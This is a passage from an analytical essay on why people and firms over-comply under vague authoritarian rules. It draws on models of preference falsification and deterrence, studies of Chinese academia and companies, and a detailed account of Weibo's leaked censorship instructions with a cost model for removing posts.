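Someone who completely agrees with the opposition (x = 1) will still back the government if the reputational advantage of doing so, f(1 − S) − F(S), is greater than her loss from lying, N(1) − N(0). If the advantage is 7 and the loss is 5, she lies. If more people join the opposition and the advantage falls to 4, she stops, which makes it a little easier for the next person to stop. Support for a hated government can therefore look solid and then collapse. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell,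 a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure.

Kuran's model distinguishes people who agree with a government from people who pretend to, but it does not distinguish fear from ambition, because the reputational benefit includes both rewards and punishments. The pressure to pretend may also come from people outside government. In an interview for Mounk's *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran said that people also worry about what their friends will think. Someone who lies about politics at a dinner party to avoid disapproval is falsifying a preference without obeying an enforcer.

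### Rewards for scholars, demands on firms

Chinese campuses have been quiet since the student-led protests of 1989, even though villagers, workers and middle-class environmentalists have protested often. In *Causes of Campus Calm* (2015), the Harvard political scientist Elizabeth Perry attributed this partly to surveillance by university "guidance counselors", who keep watch on students with the help of student informants. She also described a system of rewards. Universities hire postdoctoral researchers on short contracts and renew them only if they publish a set number of journal articles. Professors earn bonuses for publishing in the same journals. The Party's propaganda departments set the priorities for large research grants, and have earmarked many for the study of Xi Jinping's "China Dream". Perry later called the result "educated acquiescence".

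A professor who drops a risky topic for the "China Dream" because she hopes for a grant is obeying in advance. A postdoctoral researcher too busy with publication targets to think about politics isn't acting on any belief about what the Party wants, so he is not obeying in advance. Both would make a campus quieter. Perry's evidence cannot show how much each contributes, or how much is due to surveillance, because Chinese universities have grants, publication targets and surveillance all at once. Reward and punishment are also hard to separate. Perry reports severe discrimination against academics who do not win the big grants, so some may apply mostly out of fear.

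Chinese companies also do many things for officials that have little to do with their business. In *Politicizing Business*, the political scientist Ning Leng (2025) studied bus and waste-treatment companies through statistical analysis, case studies and hundreds of interviews in 15 Chinese cities between 2015 and 2019. Leng found that officials use companies for two kinds of political service that earlier researchers had overlooked. One is paying for "visibility projects", large public works whose real purpose is to advance an official's career. The other is helping to control the public, for example by paying off or suppressing people who protest against a waste incinerator and taking the blame.

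When a company pays for a mayor's pet project, officials have usually asked it to, and the company often resists. From outside, the payment may look like an attempt to win favour in advance. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q & A with Ning Leng*, Leng calls firms "involuntary" extensions of the political system because the state can punish them for saying no. Private companies resist more because they cannot count on a bailout, and some leave the industry.

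Companies that provide the same kind of service can have different motives for complying. Leng told The Wire China that a firm can expect punishment if it refuses a demand officials make of every firm in its sector, such as the demand that internet companies censor content. When only one or a few firms can provide a service, officials are often willing to offer something in return.

In Leng's account, it is officials who obey in advance. They believe a good formal evaluation is not enough to win promotion, and they try to show loyalty by guessing what the Party boss wants. They are also afraid of crossing a red line, so they compete too hard in the few areas they know are allowed, and ambition makes their projects there bigger. In the 2000s, Qingdao needed a road link across a bay. Leng thinks a tunnel would have made the most sense, but a bridge is more visible, and the mayor insisted on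 one. Bad weather limited the bridge's use, and the city ended up building the tunnel as well.

### Link's students

The Chinese government has denied Link a visa since 1996 and has never told him exactly why. Younger scholars often ask him how to avoid the same fate. Link (2013), in *The Long Shadow of Chinese Blacklists on American Academe*, recalled several students at Princeton who became cautious. One was president of the student body, and the Chinese government had invited him on a three-week trip. He wanted to know whether he could mention the Tiananmen massacre, or even say the words "Dalai Lama". Another, a graduate student, wanted to write his dissertation on Chinese democracy, but his advisers warned that it might end his access to China, so the student chose something else. Link wanted to nudge him back to the topic but felt he could not in good conscience.

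Link held back there because someone else would have suffered the consequences. Inside China the consequences can be much worse. Link told The Wire China that police may start by hinting that a person's daughter could lose her place at a good local school. He said relatives are often the first to criticise someone who speaks out, because he is putting them all at risk. Some people who stay quiet to protect their families might speak out if only they themselves were in danger. Scholars who study China sometimes say they hold back for a similar reason, to protect the people they interview.

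Another Princeton student had won a summer internship with Human Rights Watch in Washington. When she heard that Link was on a blacklist, she asked him whether the job would put her on one too. He told her that a summer internship was not nearly serious enough, but she turned it down anyway. Link later wrote that she had been "far too fearful".

If Link judged the danger correctly, this was over-compliance, since she gave up something that the Chinese government would not have punished. But he admitted in 2025 that when she asked him where the line was, he did not know, and that nobody did. The authorities had blacklisted two assistant professors, apparently for attending a conference on Xinjiang. If attending a conference could be enough to get someone blacklisted, a student could reasonably worry about working for an organisation that campaigns against Chinese government policy.

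Her decision to turn down the internship still seems defensible, like that of a publisher who drops a harmless book because there is no way to check that it is safe. Unlike the publisher, she had an expert's advice to the contrary, but he had been blacklisted himself without knowing why. If she hoped for a career that involved China, even a small risk of losing access could outweigh one summer's work. Her decision would be harder to defend if the internship had been her only route into a career she wanted.

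### Would clearer rules help?

If the Chinese government had published a complete list of the things that lead to a visa ban, and people had believed it, Link's student would probably have gone to Washington as long as internships were not on the list. But if Hitler had stated his minimum demands more clearly, Greiser would only have tried to exceed them. To restrain Greiser, Hitler would have had to set a maximum or stop rewarding excess.

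The likely effect of clearer rules therefore depends on why people go further than they have to:

| Motive | Likely response to a believable promise that an act is safe |
|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | People start doing it |
| Hope of reward | Little change, or more competition if the act also pleases superiors |
| Habit | Little change at first, perhaps more once others go ahead |
| Agreement with the enforcer | Little change, because they did not want to do it anyway |
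| Concern for others | Change only if the promise protects those people too |

These predictions rest on reasoning rather than measurement. Clearer rules may also make frightened people more cautious if the real limit is stricter than they had hoped. Leng's work gives some support to the prediction about ambition, because the officials competed hardest in areas they knew were safe. Leng's signs of real change include not only clearer limits on inspections and enforcement but also different career incentives for officials. Leng expects officials to keep making demands on firms, whatever the central government says, unless the criteria for promotion change.

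A sceptic could object that all this depends on motives, which nobody can observe. In *Private and Public Preferences*, Kuran similarly argues that a person who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, but not that he wants a change of government. Asking people about their motives does not solve the problem if, like Havel's greengrocer, they hide those motives from themselves. Many people also have several motives at once. Greiser seems to have both believed in the cause and wanted Hitler's favour.

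People with different motives react differently when their situation changes, and researchers can observe those reactions. Link says that people who have long been blacklisted gradually lose their fear, because the government has already done what they were afraid of. He speaks more freely himself. People who kept quiet out of habit or agreement would have no such reason to change. This is weak evidence, though, because governments tend to blacklist people who were already outspoken.

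A better test would compare two similar universities, only one of which gave its staff a binding written list of permitted topics. If more staff took up those topics there than at the other university, fear had probably been holding them back. If they rushed to produce far more work than anyone needed on topics the leadership seemed to favour, ambition would be the more likely explanation. If nothing changed, the reason would be harder to identify, because staff might be acting from habit or agreement, or they might not believe the list, like the Hong Kong lecturer who was still uncomfortable with a student's topic after an administrator had told her it was fine.

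## When an unclear limit deters more than a clear one

Someone who fears punishment but does not know where the limit lies might stay well back from it, or she might decide that she could get into trouble whatever she does and say everything she wants to. Her choice depends on how heavy the punishment is, how good the enforcer is at catching people, and how much she wants to speak. Models of deterrence show how these factors interact, and they are easiest to follow if everyone knows the limit at first and uncertainty is added later.

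### When everyone knows the limit

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, modelled a population that wants to express dissent and an enforcer that wants to suppress it without having to punish too many people. Each person has two fixed traits:

- Desired dissent (δ), from 0 to 1, is how much dissent she would express if nobody could punish her.
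- Boldness (β) is how much she cares about acting on that desire compared with avoiding punishment.

The enforcer chooses three things:

- Tolerance (τ), from 0 to 1, is the limit, or the most dissent it allows.
- Surveillance (ν), from 0 to 1, is how closely it watches.
- Severity (ψ) is how heavily it punishes.

Each person decides how much dissent to express, a, which can be anything from 0 up to δ. Louder dissent is easier to notice, so the enforcer notices it with probability ν + (1 − ν)a. If surveillance is 0.5, the enforcer notices mild dissent of 0.2 in 60 per cent of cases and strong dissent of 0.8 in 90 per cent. People choose a to make their utility as high as possible on average:

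U = β(1 − δ + a) − π

Here π is the punishment, which is zero if the person stays within the limit or the enforcer does not notice her. The part in brackets equals 1 when she says everything she wants to, and falls as she holds back more.

Suppose that punishment is uniform, so that anyone the enforcer catches over the limit suffers the same penalty ψ, however far over she went. A government that bars every reporter it considers hostile from its press events punishes in this way. Going slightly over the limit then makes little sense, because it risks the full penalty for a small gain. The best choice is always either to stop at the limit or to express everything. A person whose desired dissent is above the limit will express all of it only if β is greater than (1 − ν)ψ and

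δ > (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

For people with a boldness of 2, facing a limit of 0.3, surveillance of 0.5 and a severity of 1, the right-hand side, which is the threshold for defiance, comes to about 0.73. Daymude and colleagues call people whose desired dissent is 0.3 or less compliant. They say all they want to, and the enforcer leaves them alone. People between 0.3 and 0.73 censor themselves and express exactly 0.3. People above 0.73 are defiant, because they would rather risk the penalty than cut their dissent to 0.3. If the enforcer raises the severity to 1.5, the threshold rises above 1 and nobody with a boldness of 2 is defiant.

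The pattern reverses if the penalty grows with the size of the offence, like a speeding fine, and surveillance is imperfect. Small offences are then worth the risk, since the enforcer often misses them and punishes the rest lightly. People with a moderate desire to dissent may say all they want to, while those with a stronger desire hold back somewhat but still go over the limit. Daymude and colleagues assume that China punishes roughly like this. They give "lying flat", a 2021 meme about rejecting the culture of overwork, as an example of the mild dissent that stays common there.

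These examples fit the model but hardly test it. Daymude and colleagues also note that visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell right after the June 2013 news of American internet surveillance. The model predicts this drop, but so would almost any theory in which people dislike being watched.

Whichever way the enforcer punishes, people in the model who hold back stop at or above the limit. They know exactly where it is, so they would gain nothing by stopping below it. The model therefore explains why a Hong Kong bookseller might drop a book that the police have banned, but not why a freight company would refuse to deliver anything to that bookseller.

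The results also hold if people only have estimates of the limit, but each person treats her estimate as certain and leaves no margin for error. If the limit is 0.3, someone who guesses 0.2 gives up more than she needs to, and someone who guesses 0.4 goes over by accident.

### An enforcer that learns by trial and error

If the enforcer tolerates nothing, sees everything and threatens a severe enough punishment, everyone in the model falls silent and it never has to punish anyone. This policy is clear, so total self-censorship does not require vagueness, at least where the state can watch everybody and people believe its threats. Few governments could introduce such a policy overnight, and governments do not know in advance how bold their people are.

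Daymude and colleagues simulated an enforcer that starts with a random, moderate policy. In each round it picks tolerance, surveillance or severity at random and adjusts it slightly. It keeps any change that doesn't increase the sum of all the dissent people express and all the punishment it hands out.

In one run with 100,000 people, the enforcer began with a low limit on dissent but too little surveillance and too mild a punishment to enforce it, so everyone said what they wanted. The enforcer raised the limit rather than punish most of the population, and by about round 250 it allowed everything. Over the next 500 rounds, it slowly lowered the limit again while increasing surveillance and the severity of punishment. The most outspoken people toned down their dissent a little each time the limit fell, to stay within it. The boldest held out for a while and made punishment burdensome for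 the enforcer, but by round 5,000 it had suppressed nearly all dissent.

Boldness strongly affected how often this happened. When people were bold enough on average and their average desired dissent was moderate, the enforcer almost never reached the repressive policy within 10,000 rounds and ended up tolerating nearly everything. When it took an early step towards repression, it had to punish many people who did not give in, which left it worse off, so it reversed the step. Nautilus' *When Do People Speak Out Against Tyranny?* (2025) quotes Forrest as saying that a willingness to speak out early has "an outsized effect" on how long suppression takes.

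This depends heavily on how much punishing someone hurts the enforcer. In the model, a penalty that hurts a dissenter by 1 also hurts the enforcer by 1. Real punishments often hurt the enforcer much less. A university that dismisses a lecturer, or a regulator that closes a website, loses far less than the person punished. If punishment hurt the enforcer less, bold people would probably be less able to deter the enforcer.

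Daymude and colleagues connect the result to Timothy Snyder's advice not to obey in advance. The link is fairly loose, since people in the simulation respond only to the policy already in force, not to one they expect. The enforcer gains when they give in to the current policy quickly.

Their other historical parallel is the Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, when Mao Zedong invited criticism and then sent thousands of outspoken critics to penal camps and labour exile. As in the simulation, the limit first rose and then fell. But people in the simulation always know the current limit and can adjust before the enforcer acts, whereas Mao's critics were punished under a stricter limit than the one that seemed to apply when they spoke. A model of people in their position has to let them be unsure where the limit is and take that uncertainty into account.

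### When the limit could be anywhere in a range

A small example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. A writer can express anything from 0 to 1, and each unit of expression is worth 1 to her, so without a limit she would express 1. If she goes over the limit, the enforcer always notices and imposes a fixed penalty.

Suppose first that she knows the limit is 0.5, and that the penalty is 2. Stopping at 0.5 gives her 0.5, while expressing everything gives her 1 − 2 = −1, so she stops at 0.5.

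Now suppose that the limit could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, with every point equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. She can go up to 0.3 without risk, but each further 0.1 raises her chance of punishment by 25 percentage points. This adds 0.5 to her expected penalty (a quarter of the full penalty of 2) and gains her only 0.1. She therefore stops at 0.3, which leaves a margin of 0.2 below the average limit. If the true limit is 0.5, she has given up 0.2 that the enforcer would have allowed.

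A lighter penalty of 0.6 gives a different result. With a known limit she still stops at 0.5, because expressing everything would give her only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the limit is unclear, going a little past 0.3 is still a bad idea, since each further 0.1 she expresses adds 0.15 to her expected penalty. But stopping at 0.3 gives her only 0.3, and expressing everything still gives her 0.4, so she expresses everything.

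The same sums for other penalties give three ranges:

| Penalty | Known limit of 0.5 | Limit somewhere from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Expresses everything | Expresses everything |
| Between 0.5 and 0.7 | Stops at 0.5 | Expresses everything |
| Above 0.7 | Stops at 0.5 | Stops at 0.3 |

Vagueness thus widens the margin when penalties are heavy and can backfire when they are light. Even when it backfires, overall dissent may not rise, because only writers with a strong desire to speak defy the rule. At a penalty of 0.6, only a writer who wants to express more than 0.9 would defy the unclear rule, while anyone who wants to express between 0.3 and 0.9 would retreat to 0.3. In a group of ten writers whose desired expression runs from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, making the rule unclear would lead the most determined one to defy it, but the group's total expression would fall from 4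 to 3.4.

The writer in this example cares only about her average result, and she keeps a margin because doing so improves it. A writer who also disliked risk would have a further reason to keep one.

### Why the penalty for a small mistake matters

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) studied the same problem for companies facing legal standards such as "reasonable" care. They measured over-compliance from the level of care that would be best for society, rather than from what a court would accept, but their reasoning also applies here.

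They found that uncertainty has two opposing effects. A company may take less care because it might get away with doing something risky. But if a little more care makes a court less likely to find it liable, the company also has a reason to take more care than society needs. Economists who study crime had usually overlooked the second effect because they tended to assume that the chance of punishment depends on how hard the police work, not on how bad the offence is.

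Whether an unclear standard leads a company to take too much care or too little depends largely on the penalty for a slight violation. If a company that barely breaks the standard has to pay for all the harm it caused, it may take too much care. If it pays only for the harm beyond what the standard allows, a slight violation costs almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell proved that the company will then take too little care.

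The writer's case works similarly. Suppose the penalty is 2 for each unit she goes over the limit, instead of a fixed 2. With the limit still anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, her best choice is now 0.5, the average limit. She will sometimes go over by accident, but never by more than 0.2, so the penalty is small. Her margin disappears even though the rule is just as vague.

Many of the punishments that scholars and firms fear under vague political rules are closer to the fixed kind, which depend little on the size of the violation. A historian who goes slightly too far may lose her visa entirely. Jaguar Logistics risked having a whole container delayed over one suspect book. A platform deciding whether to remove a post faces a related problem, since missing one banned post may hurt it far more than deleting many harmless ones.

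Calfee and Craswell also questioned the traditional advice on setting penalties when most offenders escape. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the advice is to make the penalty ten times the harm, so that offenders do not gain on average. This penalty can be far too high when the standard is unclear. In some cases the best penalty is smaller than the harm, because companies are already too careful. A government that punishes very few people very severely under a vague rule is in effect following this advice, and should expect people to stay well within the limit. Chinese journalists, very few of whom go to prison, seem to be in roughly this position.

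All of this assumes that people know roughly what range the limit lies in. The writer knows that 0.3 is safe, but the Tang dynasty scholar in Link's essay knew of nothing that was safe. If nothing short of silence is safe, a heavy penalty can push people to say nothing. It can also make small concessions pointless, because someone who has given up half of what she wanted to say may be in almost as much danger as before.

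### What repression tells people

The writer's beliefs about the enforcer never change, but in reality people learn from arrests. This learning is central to *Fuzzy Authoritarian Rule* (Brancati and Sika, 2026), which examines governments, such as those of China and Egypt, that often leave unclear what people may express. Brancati and Sika argue that uncertainty affects what people infer from an act of repression about the government's resolve to punish dissent. They tested the idea in two laboratory experiments in Egypt and concluded that uncertainty can make repression a stronger deterrent. They therefore argue that repression works least well against the acts a government opposes most, because the government has usually made very clear that it will punish them. Brown University's short account of the book, also titled *Fuzzy Authoritarian Rule*, limits this claim to "certain forms of dissent".

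One explanation for the claim is that people learn little from an arrest that they already knew the government would make. Suppose that in any month the police have a 50 per cent chance of arresting someone for a given act if the government is determined to punish it, and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. Suppose also that people are 95 per cent sure that the government is determined to punish calls for independence, but only 30 per cent sure that it is determined to punish jokes about a mayor. An arrest for calling for independence raises the first figure to 99 per cent, and an arrest for a joke raises the second to 68 per cent. The arrest for the joke changes people's minds far more, so it should also change their behavior more.

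On these numbers, however, people still consider calling for independence more dangerous than joking about the mayor. A clear ban may already deter people so well that another arrest adds little. The larger effect of an arrest under a vague rule therefore does not show that people dissent less under vague rules than under clear ones. To test that, an experimenter would have to compare total dissent under the two kinds of rule, with the same penalty and chance of getting caught.

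Brancati and Sika's explanation competes with the idea that repression works because it frightens people. *The Psychology of State Repression* (2018) reports a test of that idea with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe. Randomly chosen participants did an exercise that made them mildly afraid, and the rest did a neutral one. The frightened group dissented less, both in their answers to hypothetical questions and in their behavior. Fear can thus reduce dissent without any change in the rules.

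Brancati and Sika say that their results challenge parts of prominent arguments linking uncertainty to negative emotions. This is compatible with the findings from Zimbabwe, since fear may well silence people while uncertainty may silence them mainly by changing what they believe. The difference matters in practice because explaining an arrest should reassure people who are drawing reasonable conclusions from it more than people who are simply frightened.

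### Experiments that change how clear a rule is

*Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) reports the cleanest experiment on clarity, though it involved no government. The researchers asked 1,620 Americans to move a circle across a screen, past a traffic light. Each participant started with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost a point every second until they reached the finish. The stated rule was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. Participants knew nobody would punish them for going early.

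For some participants the light went straight from red to green, while for others it turned yellow after 9 seconds. Without the yellow light, 58 per cent waited for green, compared with 39 per cent with it. The whole difference came from people who moved between 9 and 12 seconds, which saved them at most 15p. The share who ignored the red light from the start was the same in both groups.

When the light had no yellow phase but participants saw an earlier player set a bad example by moving after 9 seconds, compliance also fell to 39 per cent. Combining the bad example with the yellow light did not lower compliance further. Molleman and colleagues concluded that many people follow a rule until they find an excuse not to, and that one excuse is enough. In a second study, 1,606 other people disapproved less of bending the rule when there was a yellow light.

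This looks like the opposite of self-censorship under vague rules, and it fits the prediction that vagueness can backfire when penalties are light. But the yellow light did not really make the rule vague, because the instructions said to wait for green and participants saw the full sequence of colours beforehand. Anyone who thought about it could tell that moving on yellow broke the rule, so the light gave them an excuse rather than a reason for doubt. People under a vague prohibition might also use its wording as an excuse, like the mainland legal scholars who present a banned topic as history, but the authorities would have to accept the excuse for this to happen on a large scale.

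Penalties seem to change the result. In a laboratory game about speeding in which players could lose money, uncertainty about enforcement reduced violations. Players knew what counted as speeding but not how strictly the authorities would act, so this experiment tested a different kind of ambiguity. Together, the two experiments suggest that an unclear rule weakens people's sense of obligation, while unclear enforcement makes them more afraid. A vague prohibition in an authoritarian state usually involves both kinds of ambiguity, and neither experiment can show which effect would be stronger there.

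### When silence is not safe either

Saying less is not the safe choice for everyone, though models of self-censorship usually treat it as one. Fan, Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Gender and Political Compliance Under Authoritarian Rule*, studied teachers at Confucius Institutes, which the Chinese government funds to teach Chinese language and culture abroad. Their month of training included one three-hour lecture on politics, where they were told to defend China's interests and create a positive image of the country, but not how. According to the training materials, teachers who broke these principles and were "a bad influence" could lose their contracts, but the materials did not define "a bad influence". If a student raised Taiwan, a teacher might fail to defend China's interests by staying silent or harm its image by arguing.

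In 2019 Fan and colleagues surveyed 284 of these teachers, who worked in more than 70 countries. They reminded a randomly chosen group of the government's principles for people on official business abroad and showed another group a neutral statement. Then they asked what a teacher should do if a student or colleague suggested that Taiwan and China were two independent countries. The reminder made men more likely to state the official position and close the discussion, but made women more likely to allow an open discussion. In their written explanations, both men and women said their approach would serve the government's goals better.

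The experiment did not vary how clear the rules were, since no group received specific instructions. It shows that people may respond to vague demands by speaking, and that they may do so in opposite ways, but it does not show that they would have behaved differently under clear demands. The difference between men and women is also less certain than it may seem, because gender was one of 14 characteristics that Fan and colleagues had planned to examine, and they had not predicted a major difference. If none of the 14 mattered and the tests were independent, there would be about a 51 per cent chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

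The finding does have some further support, however, from a third group of teachers, who read a reminder to avoid conflict with people who disagree with them. The results suggested that a wish to avoid conflict influenced the women but not the men. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that men and women had learned different ways of dealing with other people. They do not expect the same pattern where people can safely stay silent, for example when deciding whether to post a political opinion on social media.

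### How far laboratory results reach

Experiments can isolate the effect of a rule's clarity by varying it while holding the penalty constant. That effect is almost impossible to isolate in historical cases. Hong Kong's national security law, for example, introduced vague offences and heavy penalties together when it took effect in 2020, so the events alone don't show how much of the caution that followed was due to each.

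But experimenters cannot threaten anyone with prison or the end of a career. They are mostly limited to small sums of money, mild emotions and hypothetical questions. The theory predicts that vagueness will add most to people's caution when penalties are heavy, and a laboratory cannot reproduce those conditions. If a vague rule with light penalties deters no one in an experiment, that is also what the theory predicts.

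Participants also face an unclear rule for only a few minutes, usually alone, and can trust the experimenter to keep to the stated terms. Scholars in Hong Kong have lived with unclear rules for years and cannot be as sure that the authorities will not change the limit. Over time they could become more cautious as control parables spread, or less cautious as they learn what they can get away with.

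The participants in Zimbabwe were opposition supporters, so their choices are better evidence about dissent than those of Americans moving a circle past a traffic light. But the most frightened people in an authoritarian state may refuse to join any study about politics. Those who agree are probably bolder than average, and if so, experiments will tend to underestimate how much people hold back.

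## How Chinese platforms are made to censor their users

Chinese internet companies work under vague rules with heavy penalties, the combination that should make them most cautious. But a platform's caution mostly restricts its users' speech rather than its own, and it has to judge millions of posts a day. The best-documented example is Weibo, a microblogging site similar to Twitter and owned by Sina, because a former employee leaked its internal instructions.

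Much of what outsiders know about censors' work comes from Liu Lipeng, who joined Weibo's censorship department in Tianjin in 2011. *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (Yi-Ling Liu, 2026) describes him as a recent graduate who had never heard of Weibo and wanted a job near his family.

### What happens to a post

Software checked posts for sensitive words before any person saw them. It marked phrases such as "Tiananmen massacre" in red and blocked them. It marked milder words, such as "government", in orange, and a reviewer then read the post and decided what to do. Reviewers got through about 3,000 posts an hour, or one every 1.2 seconds.

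Even at that speed, the reviewers saw only a small part of the site. *The business of censorship*, the Committee to Protect Journalists' analysis of the leaked instructions, cites a Reuters estimate that the department processed about 3 million posts a day in 2013. State media had put the total number of posts at around 100 million a day in 2011. If both figures are roughly right, about 97 per cent of posts never reached a reviewer.

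A reviewer who objected to a post could delete it, stop other users from sharing it, hide it from searches or make it visible only to its author. The last method was among Weibo's most common, and the author usually didn't know it had been used. Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, describe a general move towards covert censorship. In 2016, for example, WeChat stopped telling users when it had blocked their messages.

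Weibo also reviewed posts differently depending on who wrote them. In CPJ's interview *Read and delete*, the unnamed source of the leak says that Weibo sorted users into groups. Reviewers read everything that well-known critics of the government posted, as soon as it appeared. They also read every post by ordinary users who often complained about the government, and studied these posts for new ways of getting round the filter. In 2011, managers told reviewers to leave posts by delegates to China's annual legislative session alone, even if the software had flagged them.

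Reviewers collected some censored posts in what they called the "big form" and sent it to headquarters in Beijing, which passed it to the city's public security bureau. The police sometimes replied with orders to delete more. The source had not heard inside the company of any particular arrest that followed, but he said police used the information to harass people around the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre and after protests. He also remembered a manager asking for the form because the police needed it to arrest people.

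Other companies have automated part of this. In *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues examined the video platform YY in 2015. When a user typed certain keywords, the app sent the company the full message and the identities of the sender and recipient. Tian Ge, a rival, gave the police in the city of Jinhua the same access to its platforms as its own monitors had. But platforms do not report everyone who breaks the rules. Batke and Edelson cite a 2021 study by Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller, which found that a user's influence and the number of people sharing a post mattered more than the post's topic.

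### How an order reaches the reviewers

The Weibo logs run to several hundred pages and cover April 2011 to late 2014. Each document contains the instructions for one shift. According to CPJ's source, an order usually began with a government agency, and even the Ministry of Agriculture could have a post removed. The agency sent the order over a messaging app to a government-relations specialist at Sina. The specialist passed it to the managers of the censorship department, who told the reviewers what to do.

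Most of these directives were clear and urgent, and named an account to close or a post to delete. The specialist also went to government meetings to study the "spirit" of other, larger meetings, and came back with guidance that the source called very vague. Managers had to turn both the directives and the guidance into instructions that a reviewer could apply in about a second.

In January 2013, journalists at *Southern Weekly*, a newspaper in Guangdong, discovered that someone had rewritten their New Year editorial to praise the Communist Party. On 3 January the Party's propaganda department reportedly banned reporters and editors from discussing the editorial on any public platform. According to the logs, Weibo's managers told reviewers that day to remove attacks on the provincial propaganda chief, whom the journalists blamed, but to leave ordinary negative posts alone, and the next day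 told them not to be stricter than Tencent, which ran a competing microblog.

By 7 January the instruction was mainly to stop people from sharing posts, and to hide only extreme ones, such as calls for protest. It included the warning "Do not overkill." Two days later the publisher of another newspaper threatened to resign over an order to reprint an official editorial about the dispute, and managers wanted that news "completely killed".

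Managers gave reviewers much less discretion over posts about Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where many people belong to the Uyghur minority. After an attack on a police station there in July 2011, they told reviewers to allow reposts of official news, censor criticism of the police or of ethnic policy, and be careful because the police were watching.

Companies also act before they receive orders. In Global Voices' *Confessions from a Chinese censorship worker* (2023), a platform censor says one of her two main tasks was to gather news about China from foreign media and dissidents' posts, so that the platform's staff knew what was circulating.

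CPJ could not verify its source's account, and Sina would not confirm that the logs were real. The source said he had left in 2013, but the logs continue for at least another year, and CPJ does not explain how he got the later ones. His career closely matches that of Liu Lipeng, who made the logs fully public after he moved to the United States, according to Radio Free Asia's *Former Chinese Censor Calls on Social Media Users to Stand Up*. The accounts of work at Weibo may therefore depend heavily on one man. However, the instructions of 3 January fit a directive that the website China Digital Times had published separately, which is some evidence that the logs are real.

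### What a company can lose

Fanfou was China's first microblogging platform. In 2009, after its users posted information about deadly riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, the authorities closed it for 16 months. Several of its competitors also failed to censor quickly enough and had to shut down. Weibo carried only what official media reported about the riots, and became the largest microblog in the country. By the time Fanfou reopened, another company had taken its market.

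Sina complied with political censorship, but in 2014, during a government campaign against online pornography, regulators still fined it 5.1 million yuan and temporarily revoked some of its licences. Its share price fell. Knockel and colleagues point out that companies cannot easily predict such campaigns.

Managers passed the pressure on to reviewers by warning them that poor work could get Weibo closed, according to CPJ's source. They also rewarded diligent reviewers, as the novelist Murong Xuecun, whose Weibo account had almost four million followers before the company cancelled it, describes in *Me and My Censor*. When one of Liu Lipeng's colleagues discovered an account belonging to Wang Dan, a leader of the 1989 protests, a senior manager came from Beijing to praise the colleague and gave him a bonus of 400 yuan. Reviewers then earned roughly 2,000 to 3,000 yuan a month.

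Staff at other companies also judged their work mainly by what they failed to censor. Treacy (2022), in *I helped build ByteDance's vast censorship machine*, quotes a former ByteDance employee's account from the technology news site Protocol. The employee could not recall any major political trouble with the government, "meaning we did our jobs". A team that deleted far too much could still fully meet that standard.

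### Why it pays to remove lawful posts

A platform can make two kinds of error. It can leave up a banned post, meaning one that the authorities would punish it for, or it can remove a lawful one. Suppose that the first error costs the company M on average, including a small chance of closure, and the second costs it K, because users get annoyed and have less to read. If the chance that a post is banned is p, then:

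- Leaving it up costs pM on average.
- Removing it costs (1 − p)K on average.

Removing the post is cheaper whenever pM is greater than (1 − p)K, which is the same as

p > K / (K + M)

If a company loses 99 times as much by missing a banned post as by removing a lawful one, it does better to remove any post with more than a 1 per cent chance of being banned. Among 100 posts that each have a 2 per cent chance, on average two are banned and 98 are lawful. If K is the loss from removing one lawful post, the company loses an average of 2 × 99K = 198K by leaving them all up and only 98K by removing them all, so it removes all 100.

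Those 98 removals are over-compliance, even though the company has judged the odds correctly. If it knew exactly which posts were banned, it would have no reason to remove a lawful one, however heavy the penalty.

A company can reduce its uncertainty by paying someone to read the post. But even if reviewers never made mistakes, this would be cheaper than deleting the post unread only if the reviewer's time cost less than (1 − p)K. An ordinary user's post may be worth too little to the company to justify paying a reviewer.

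Nobody outside these companies has measured M or K, and 99 is an invented ratio. But Weibo's keyword list behaved as the rule predicts. In early 2011, people trying to organise protests used "McDonald's" and "combo No. 3" as code words, and Weibo added both to its list. Both stayed on the list until the end of 2012, which CPJ's source attributed partly to slowness and partly to caution. While he worked at Weibo, the list grew from 2,000 words to more than 10,000. He thought this made censorship worse because it gave reviewers so much more to read.

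The rule may also explain why the government would not want to give companies a complete list of banned words. Batke and Edelson argue that a platform with such a list could ignore anything not on it and still claim to have obeyed. Without a list, a platform has reason to remove anything that might be banned. They add that officials cannot publicly list some topics, such as the Tiananmen massacre, without reminding people of them.

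### What pushes the other way

Platforms make money from active users, so removing a lawful post that many people want to read costs them revenue. If missing a banned post is only nine times as bad for a platform as losing a lawful one, the threshold for removal rises from 1 to 10 per cent, and the 100 posts in the example stay up. Batke and Edelson cite research by Blake Miller showing that platforms sometimes disobey censorship directives in order to keep users engaged.

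The order not to be stricter than Tencent suggests that Weibo worried about losing users to a rival. That worry protects users from heavy censorship only if some rival is more lenient. If regulators put the same pressure on every platform, each company can censor heavily without losing many users. People also sometimes choose more heavily censored platforms because of the users or conversations they find there, according to Daniela Stockmann, a political scientist quoted by Batke and Edelson.

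A company can also take more chances if officials are unlikely to notice its mistakes. If they notice only one missed post in ten, the average cost of a miss falls from 99 to 9.9 times K, and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. To detect more of these misses, the Cyberspace Administration hired a research institute in 2020 to build a system that would post illicit material on commercial platforms and test how they responded.

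Measures milder than deletion can lead to less censorship or more. A platform may stop people from sharing a post instead of deleting it, which limits the trouble the post can cause but leaves it up for some readers. Secretly hiding a post from everyone except its author silences it almost as completely as deletion. Because the author is less likely to notice and complain, the platform risks less when it hides a lawful post by mistake, so it has a reason to hide more of them.

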